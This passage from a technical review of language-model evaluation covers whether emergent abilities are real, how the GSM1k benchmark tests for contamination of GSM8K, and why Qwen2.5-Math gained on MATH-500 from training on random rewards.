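The evidence for a bend in the curves at the threshold comes from only three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on the four hard datasets. Public models add no evidence, since the largest Pythia model is still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's makers published no such curves for those tests. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this corpus and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens). Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on later tasks after a shift in the data. Equal loss means equal scores only when the training data are the same, and Du and colleagues claim no more than that.

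### Chance on the Brier score

Accuracy counts each MMLU answer as either right or wrong, so the metric itself could produce a jump. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability that the model gives to the correct option and the Brier score. The curves for both metrics bend at the same threshold as the accuracy curve.

The Brier score needs some care, because it also improves *before* the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not progress on the task. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four options. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets

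(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75.

A model that always answers A with complete certainty scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives all four options equal probability scores 0.75. Neither model can identify the correct answers, so the score can fall smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 as a model learns only to spread its probability more evenly. A model beats a uniform guess only if it scores below 0.75, and no checkpoint above the loss threshold did.

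Du and colleagues have a good reply to the 2023 experiment on LaMDA, in which switching to the Brier score made the jumps disappear. They calculated the chance level for the rescored tasks, assuming that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had divided the score by the number of options, and found that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. If that assumption is right, the smooth curve mostly reflected small models becoming less badly calibrated.

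A model can have a Brier score worse than 0.75 and still know something, though. For example, an overconfident model that is always certain and right half the time scores 1.0. This was not the case for Du's models, because their accuracy was also stuck at about 25%, which is chance level. MMLU is also unlikely to have been too coarse to detect an improvement, since with 14,042 questions the standard error of a chance score is about 0.4 percentage points.

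Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric, so its flat stretch could still come from exact-match scoring, as the 2023 mirage argument would predict. Their evidence against that argument comes from the two multiple-choice exams.

### A bend or a jump

Berti and colleagues describe these results as abrupt improvements, but Du and colleagues themselves write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is low enough. In their formula, the score above chance is zero until the loss falls to a threshold η, then rises as the loss falls further, so the curve bends at η but does not jump.

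Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo denied that changes in ability are "sharp and unpredictable", and the bend is not very sharp. It looks even gentler when plotted against the logarithm of model size, because each equal drop in loss requires multiplying model size by a larger factor than the last.

"Unpredictable" fits better. Someone who had only the checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 would see accuracy at chance and no sign on any of the three metrics that it was about to rise. Once a training run has located the threshold, the position changes. Loss follows a regular law, so one can calculate that with a fixed amount of data the climb will begin at

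*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub>(η − *L*<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−1/α</sup>

parameters, where *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that no increase in size can remove and *N*<sub>0</sub> and α are fitted constants. But somebody has to cross the threshold first.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, after analysing 1,186 models from a public leaderboard on six of them, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. However, Sun and Wang pooled models with very different training and compared them largely by size. If ability depends on loss, models of the same size will cross the threshold at different points, and pooling them will blur the bend.

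The clearest case of a sharp transition on a continuous metric involves memorisation, which requires no reasoning. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar threshold appeared as model size increased, and both transitions showed up in the loss on held-out text as well as in accuracy. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a learner with limited capacity to divide among its data.

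### The same model, trained hundreds of times

Most of the curves in this dispute have one model at each size, but training involves a good deal of chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and, usually, the order of the data. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single starting weight by about 10<sup>−10</sup> can have the same effect as choosing new random values for all the weights.

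In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how variation between random seeds affects scaling curves. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in the seed. The smallest models all failed. At many of the larger sizes, the models split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. Bigger models were more likely to be in the successful group.

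An invented example shows how this can produce almost any curve. Suppose that failed runs score zero:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Score of a successful run | Mean of all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 60 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 70 | 28 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 80 | 48 | 80 |
| 5 | 80% | 90 | 72 | 90 |

The mean score rises steadily with model size, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 80. A researcher who trains one model at each size has about an 18% chance of seeing exactly that jump (0, 0, 0, 80, 90). There is also about a 1 in 170 chance that every model succeeds, in which case the scores rise in a straight line from 50 to 90.

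The real results looked much like this. The most common accuracy on addition jumped at a certain model size, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually. On a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a clear emergence curve and another produced a nearly straight line. Averaging can also mislead. As the counting models got wider, their mean accuracy fell and then recovered because the chance that a run succeeded dipped, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

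One change was abrupt when all the runs were considered together. No two-layer model learned to add the longer numbers well, but a group of three-layer models was highly successful. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a single run at each size would probably put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether exact match was creating the two groups. They scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure, and the groups were still there. They avoided averaging over the whole answer because errors are rare and an average would hide them. But a worst-token score is also strict, because one bad digit is enough to spoil it, so edit distance would have been a more direct test of the 2023 argument.

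Their experiment on grammar is less open to this objection. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the questions in the training data were consistent with two different rules. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned English grammar moves the main auxiliary verb and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of 80 six-layer models, most got 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules and some got 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. The two groups of six-layer models had learned different rules, so changing the metric would not remove the split between them.

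The evidence for language models of realistic size is weaker. Training hundreds of them would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models, replaced their final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU practice questions. With 10% MMLU data, 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, and the split was statistically significant on a continuous loss (p < 0.001). But the lower group scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because its models did not produce valid answers. Many models in the upper group scored only around chance. The experiment therefore shows models suddenly learning to answer in the right format, rather than learning to reason.

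We can't tell from these results how much the famous jumps depended on luck. GPT-3's score of 80% on three-digit addition came from one model of that size, and nobody has trained another 199 to see how much the score varies.

### Probability on the wrong options

As Du's threshold shows, accuracy on MMLU does not rise steadily, even though pre-training loss falls steadily and a model's probability for the correct answer tends to rise with scale. The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that this is because accuracy also depends on the model's probabilities for the wrong options, which makes it harder to predict.

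They found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options usually rise together. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong one 2%, with the rest spread over other possible outputs. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%, because it has learned what sort of answer fits the question. The right answer is now ten times as likely, but the model still gets the question wrong. A still larger model gives them 30% and 20% and gets the question right.

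Du and colleagues make the same point against Xia and colleagues, who had reported smooth progress on almost all of BIG-Bench by tracking only how well models predicted the correct option. The models had also been getting better at predicting the wrong options, and the two trends diverged only late in training. The curve for the right answer can therefore rise smoothly while models make no progress in telling right answers from wrong ones. Oddly, a follow-up by all three of the mirage paper's authors agrees with Du and colleagues, supporting the mirage paper's critics on this point.

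For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question, but they do not know whether such forecasts would be accurate enough to be useful.

### Forecasts from small models

Jason Wei said a smooth metric would be valuable if it could predict a jump in exact match. As of late 2026, researchers can come close to this on at least one benchmark, though most forecasting methods need a model that has already started to improve.

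Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy directly to the amount of computation used in training, *C*:

accuracy = exp(−*A*/*C*<sup>α</sup>).

This is the same form that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used for the probability of a single token, with computation in place of model size. Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit. The average error was about 2 percentage points over twelve benchmarks and 5.6 on GSM8K. They left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the formula describes a rise that is already under way and cannot predict when one will begin.

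*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier checkpoints. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula. The network also relies on past scores, which provide little information for prediction when they have stayed flat for a long time.

One way around this is to measure something other than the score. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the solution's tokens well. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of one 7-billion-parameter model's training, they forecast its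 accuracy at 1.4 million steps with an average error of 2.4 points across ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Forecasts from general loss and from the amount of computation had average errors of 5.9 and 5.5 points. But the method did worse than a simple fit to computation on some of the ten benchmarks, and Patel and colleagues have not shown that it can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests.

The same study shows how much Du's result depends on a shared corpus. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families on reasoning benchmarks. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' true order, while a combination of the study's measures reached 0.81.

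The most impressive forecast is in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), which makes a benchmark easier by degrees until even small models can score on it. One method reveals the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of its words masked. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. With no hints, the models tested on GSM8K scored near zero until training used about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. With half the words of the solution visible, nearly all of them scored above 7%, including models trained with a thousandth of that computation.

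Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a bigger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues could therefore fit one S-shaped surface to accuracy across help and model size, with a flat floor for models still at chance, and use it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no help. From models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same models was off by 13 points. Over several model families and three benchmarks, including AIME, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

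They chose the shape of the surface after seeing results that included the larger models, so the forecast was not blind. It is still close to what Wei asked for, since the small models' unaided scores gave almost no warning of the rise. Although the unaided curve remains just as steep, the result also counts against treating a near-zero score as the complete absence of an ability, because small models that fail a problem alone can get further when given part of the solution.

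### In-context learning

Researchers also dispute why scores rise with scale. Lu and colleagues raised this question in their 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Most of the famous emergence results came from prompts that included such examples.

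According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without giving examples in the prompt. The models did only slightly better than guessing and showed no emergent abilities, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which depends on a command of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, generally improves performance without producing genuine reasoning, and that the apparent reasoning abilities need in-context learning.

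The experiment supports the claim that these models needed examples, but it is much weaker evidence that they were not reasoning. Examples can help in at least two ways. They may only show the model what the task is and how to write the answer, in which case a model without them fails for the same reason as Zhao's lower group on MMLU. Or the model may work out a rule from the examples and apply it to a new case, which looks a good deal like reasoning by the behavioural definition, provided the answers stay right when irrelevant details change. Removing the examples lowers the score in both cases, so we can't use the drop to distinguish between them. If larger models make better use of examples, the question of emergence becomes how that ability grows with scale.

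Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made the result outdated, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K. Newer models do make it hard to argue that language models in general are near chance without examples. But a high score does not identify the source of the ability any better than a low one did, and contamination could raise the score.

### What each side has established

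Critics of emergence have won most of the argument that jumps can be predicted. Models with similarly low exact-match scores often differ in ways that a better metric can detect, and on GSM8K those differences were enough to forecast the rise. But the critics can no longer claim that a continuous metric will generally remove a jump. Their main tool for multiple-choice tests was the Brier score, and much of its smooth improvement can occur while a model still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

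Defenders of emergence have good evidence of a real turning point on MMLU and C-Eval, and of individual models that either learn a rule or don't. Neither finding shows what Wei and colleagues originally claimed, that models suddenly and unpredictably gain an ability once they pass a certain size. In Du's results, scores climb gradually once loss falls below a threshold. In Zhao's, individual models do leap, but the probability that a model learns the rule mostly changes slowly with size.

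There is less to report about reasoning. MMLU tests knowledge as much as inference, so either could raise a model's score above chance. The grammar experiment comes closest to identifying how a model reaches its answers, but only because the right rule and the shortcut give different results on the test sentences.

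## GSM1k: a new test written to match an old one

GSM8K's test problems and solutions are public, so a model's high score on them may come partly from memory. A tester can check this by writing new problems of the same kind and difficulty, keeping them unpublished, and comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

In 2019, researchers built new tests to match existing image-recognition benchmarks. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did the same for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, and called their new benchmark GSM1k. They worked at Scale AI, a company that sells human-written data to AI developers. Swapping the numbers in old problems would have been cheaper, but it covers only a small part of the ways grade-school problems can vary.

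A model's accuracy drop from GSM8K to GSM1k has three possible parts:

drop = gain from familiarity with GSM8K + extra difficulty of GSM1k + luck.

Only the gain from familiarity is of interest, so the inference depends on showing that the new problems are no harder.

### Matching the difficulty

Scale AI spent about $180,000 on annotators, who worked without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps. The step counts were assigned in the same proportions as in GSM8K. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price per share that gives a total profit of $24. Other annotators solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The new problems still tended to have larger answers than the old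 ones, and models do worse with large numbers, so the team discarded more problems until the answer sizes matched. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 made the final set (an earlier version of the paper gives 1,250).

Zhang and colleagues then checked the match in three ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on text from before GSM8K was released, did about equally well on both tests.

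These checks would have revealed a large mismatch but could easily have missed a small one. With so few solvers, the difference between 4.07 and 4.36 has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could still be a tenth harder by this measure. The largest GPT-2 model solved under 1% of each set, too few for its scores to show much difference between them.

### The drops

The version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* published at NeurIPS 2024 reports drops of up to 8 percentage points. An earlier version had reported up to 13. The final results cover 63 models under two prompts. The standard prompt contains five worked problems from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative contains eight problems from elsewhere. Some of the results, in per cent and percentage points, are:

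| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
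| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

For a model that gets half the problems right, the standard error of the drop is about 2 points. With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and two did significantly better, by a two-sided test at the 5% level. (The paper's p-values are labelled two-tailed but are one-tailed, which makes the drops look a little more certain than they are.) Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in each direction, so at least some of the drops are probably real. But only five of the 17 are still significant with the alternative prompt.

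The oddest case is DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k with the standard prompt, but 76.0% and 69.6% with the alternative. The grading program, which takes the last number in the output as the answer, had presumably marked most of the model's correct answers wrong under the standard prompt. To check how much this affected other models, Zhang and colleagues had people read the answers of 11 models. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 82.5% to 95.2% on GSM1k, and by about as much on GSM8K. Ten of the 11 models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored at most 1.7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

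Even the models with the largest drops could solve new problems. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B with further training in mathematics, got three-quarters of GSM1k right. That rules out rote recall as the main source of its score and is some evidence of reasoning in the behavioural sense. It is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers, since it could have learned a set of routines for problems of this type.

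### Could GSM1k simply be harder?

All 16 models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K with the standard prompt did worse on GSM1k. This may be partly because of the test itself. If GSM1k is slightly harder, it would hurt models in this range most, because many of the problems are at the edge of their ability. An unlucky draw of problems would also lower all their scores, since every model took the same two tests.

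Pythia-12B's score, which fell from 4.9% to 3.0% with the alternative prompt, is another hint. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends Pythia models as a low-contamination control because their training text predates GSM8K's wide circulation. If familiarity can't explain the drop, it must come from luck or a difference in difficulty.

Llama 2 70B is the best evidence that GSM1k is not much harder than GSM8k. It is in the middle of the range, yet it lost less than a point with one prompt and gained 1.3 points with the other. A general difference in difficulty might account for a drop of a point or two in every model, but it is a poor explanation for Yi-6B-Chat's 8-point drop.

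Braun proposes testing the match further by training a simple classifier to tell GSM8K problems from GSM1k problems by their text, which would take little work. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the comparison would be better supported. If it succeeded, one could look at which features distinguished the new problems. As of August 2026, Braun had not run this check.

### Likelihood as a sign of contamination

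Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether the models with the biggest drops were also the ones that gave the highest probability to the GSM8K test set. For each problem they calculated

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token *x*<sub>*i*</sub> after reading the tokens before it, and *c* is the number of characters in the text. Dividing by characters makes the figure comparable between models that cut text into tokens differently.

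The rank correlation between this likelihood and the drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03), up from 0.32 in the earlier version. The number appears as *r*² in the abstract, but the p-value makes sense only if it is the correlation itself. Likelihood therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by drop.

That leaves a lot unexplained, and some cases fit badly. Mixtral-8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite a fairly low likelihood. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these scores passed on information about GSM8K's solutions even if the problems themselves never appeared. The Llemma models hardly dropped,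 although their likelihoods were high and their public training data contains several GSM8K problems.

Likelihood is a weak sign of contamination. A model can give high probability to a word problem because it has read that problem, or because it has read thousands like it. Comparing the probability of GSM8K's text with that of GSM1k's would remove some of this ambiguity, but light exposure may still leave no detectable trace. Braun cites tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions once or twice. Given one question the model had seen and one it hadn't, a loss-based detector identified the seen question 48% of the time for one benchmark and 50% for the other, which is no better than chance.

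### Contamination and tuning to the benchmark

A developer can also raise a GSM8K score without training on any GSM8K test problems. They might train the model on thousands of similar generated problems, teach it the expected answer format, or train several versions and release the one that scores best. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where test examples enter the training data. Either can cause overfitting to a benchmark, meaning that a model's score overstates how well it does on similar new problems.

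Contamination and tuning to GSM8K's style need different remedies, because removing test problems from the training data only addresses contamination. A drop on GSM1k could come from either or both. GSM1k may also miss some tuning, because its writers copied GSM8K's style closely, so practice on that style should help on both tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination probably explains only part of the drops, and the outliers in their likelihood test support this conclusion.

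### Why strong models barely drop

The small drops of the strongest models are easy to misread as proof of clean training data. Suppose that a model can solve a share *a* of new problems and has memorised a share *m* of the old test. If it always gets the memorised problems right, and they are otherwise typical, it will score *a* + *m*(1 − *a*) on the old test, so that

drop = *m*(1 − *a*).

The drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k measures how much memorisation raised a model's score, but it is a poor guide to how much of GSM8K the model has seen. A model that solves 40% of new problems and has memorised half of GSM8K drops by 30 points, while one that solves 95% and has memorised just as much drops by 2.5. By this crude formula, Yi-6B-Chat would need to have memorised only 12% of GSM8K to drop by 8 points. GPT-4o, which fell from 96.2% to 94.9% when people read its answers, would need to have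 memorised about a quarter, although a fall that small could also be chance.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why frontier models' scores did not drop on GSM1k: the models reason well enough not to need memorised answers, or their developers were more careful about contamination. They lean towards better reasoning because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and they doubt that the company would have cleaned the data for that model alone. The final results weaken this argument, because the small Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 drops by only 0.9 points with the standard prompt. Still, GPT-4o could solve about 95% of GSM1k's unpublished grade-school problems, whatever it had memorised.

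We can learn little more about the best models from GSM8K. By 2024 they scored within a few points of perfect, and disputed reference answers may account for some of the remaining gap.

### Matched tests since 2024

*Benchmark Inflation* (October 2024) sets a stricter standard than Scale AI's for matching a new test to an old one. It accepts a match only if four separate statistical tests all fail to show that the old and new questions come from different distributions. These tests can still miss a real difference, especially when the sets of questions are small. The team built a matching test for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found inflated scores among the twenty models they tried.

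*Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports GSM1k results for SDAR-Chat, a family of models that write text a block at a time. The researchers suspected contamination because these general-purpose chat models sometimes beat their own reasoning-trained models on GSM8K. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 88.4% on GSM8K to 86.2% on GSM1k with one block size, and from 88.3% to 83.2% with another. The 4-billion model fell by 3.6 and 6.7 points. These drops are about as large as those of 2024 and have the same three possible explanations.

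GSM1k is also becoming less useful because future models may train on its problems. Scale AI at first released only 50 of them and promised to publish the rest by the end of 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. The full set is now on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Competition problems set after a model's training avoid this difficulty for a while, but they match older tests less closely.

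The most direct evidence of contamination now comes from models that recite test problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have had no training as assistants, by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. It counted a GSM8K problem as leaked only if a model then wrote out the problem's full question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 0.8% of the GSM8K test set, two other models recited 4.4% and 5.1%, and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80.1%.

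ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% if every problem it recited counts as wrong. ERNIE recited all but 19.9% of the problems, so the adjusted score could not have been higher than that. It got about 86% of the unrecited problems right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. It may have memorised some problems without reciting them, so 86% is not a clean measure of its ability. Still, a model can memorise most of a test and get only a small part of its score from doing so.

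## Qwen2.5 and MATH-500: gains from training on random rewards

Contamination can also mislead researchers about whether a training method works. In 2025, Alibaba's open-weight mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than 20 percentage points on MATH-500 after training that rewarded its answers at random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gain had to come from something already in the model or from the way testers measured it.

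### Training on answers that a program can check

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers use it to make reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to write out a solution. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

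Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which judges each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one of four attempts is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

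The advantages of the attempts at a problem always add up to zero. When the rewards are random, training is therefore as likely to discourage a correct attempt as to encourage it, and one would expect these effects to cancel out.

### The experiment

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule between runs. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 problems from MATH, where it scored 49.4% before this training. The table shows the gains in percentage points, both for this model and, for comparison, for OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

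| Attempts that earn a reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | OLMo2-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 | Clear gain |
| A random half | +21.4 | +10.2 | No clear gain |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 | No clear gain |
| Those with any answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 | No clear gain |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team kept only training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. They suggest this might help because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, and because the model still has to produce an answer that the program can find.

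The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with all the non-random rewards. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. The standard error of a score near 50% on MATH-500 is about 2.2 points, so an unlucky selection of test problems can't explain a difference this large between model families.

On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, training with correct rewards worked clearly better than training with the other rewards. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

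### A low starting score

Some of the gain could be had without any training, by testing the original model properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested original. They suspect that the low starting scores came from unsuitable prompts, poor extraction of answers and the wrong sampling settings, among other things.

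Shao's team reports in a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the model gained from 300 steps of training on random rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, identified one likely reason for these gains. Qwen's official chat template, fixed text that marks a prompt as a conversation, sharply lowers the scores of the base models, which were not trained on conversations. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it already had without the template.

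So the model may mostly have learned to handle the prompt. This doesn't explain why random rewards were enough to teach it that, or why they worked so much better on Qwen than on Llama or OLMo.

### Contamination and the truncated-problem test

Wu and colleagues think that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500 and that training made the memorised answers easier to retrieve. To check, they gave models the first part of each problem and had them complete it. A model that was not trained on a problem can sometimes predict how it ends, but it should rarely reproduce the exact wording, and it has little chance of answering correctly from only the first part.

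One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power", matching the original word for word, and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question, about divisors.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
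|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (an easier competition than AIME) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems, while Llama did so for 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. The 60% cutoff affects the results because shorter endings are easier to guess. When shown 80% of each problem, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems.

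This is much stronger evidence of contamination than the model assigning a high likelihood to the benchmark's text. It leaves little doubt that Qwen2.5 had trained on many of the MATH-500 problems, but it doesn't show that memorization caused the gain from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the training on problems that the model could not have memorised. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on another 300, with either five or ten steps of calculation. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

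The result fits the contamination explanation, but the control problems are not just newer than those in MATH-500. MATH-500 has word problems with short answers, while these expressions often have answers such as 6490.42220471333. The model almost never got one exactly right, so the team replaced the 0-or-1 reward with one based on how close the answer came. Random rewards might fail on long decimal arithmetic for reasons unrelated to memorization. New competition problems would be a better control, and the small gains on AIME 2025 provide some evidence of this kind.

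Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 and worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a few middle layers of Qwen, where they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons.

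They counted a question as memorised if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes most of what they wanted to prove. One of their two main contaminated benchmarks was Minerva Math, chosen partly because its scores shifted so much, yet Qwen could complete almost none of its problems in Wu's truncated-problem test. Either that test misses some kinds of exposure, or random and wrong rewards can raise scores without help from memorised problems.

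### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues proposed instead that training strengthens habits from pre-training, some of which happen to be useful. They studied in detail the habit of writing Python code. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted what the program would print. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language.

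Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for those without, this switch alone would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the actual gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code mainly on problems suited to code.

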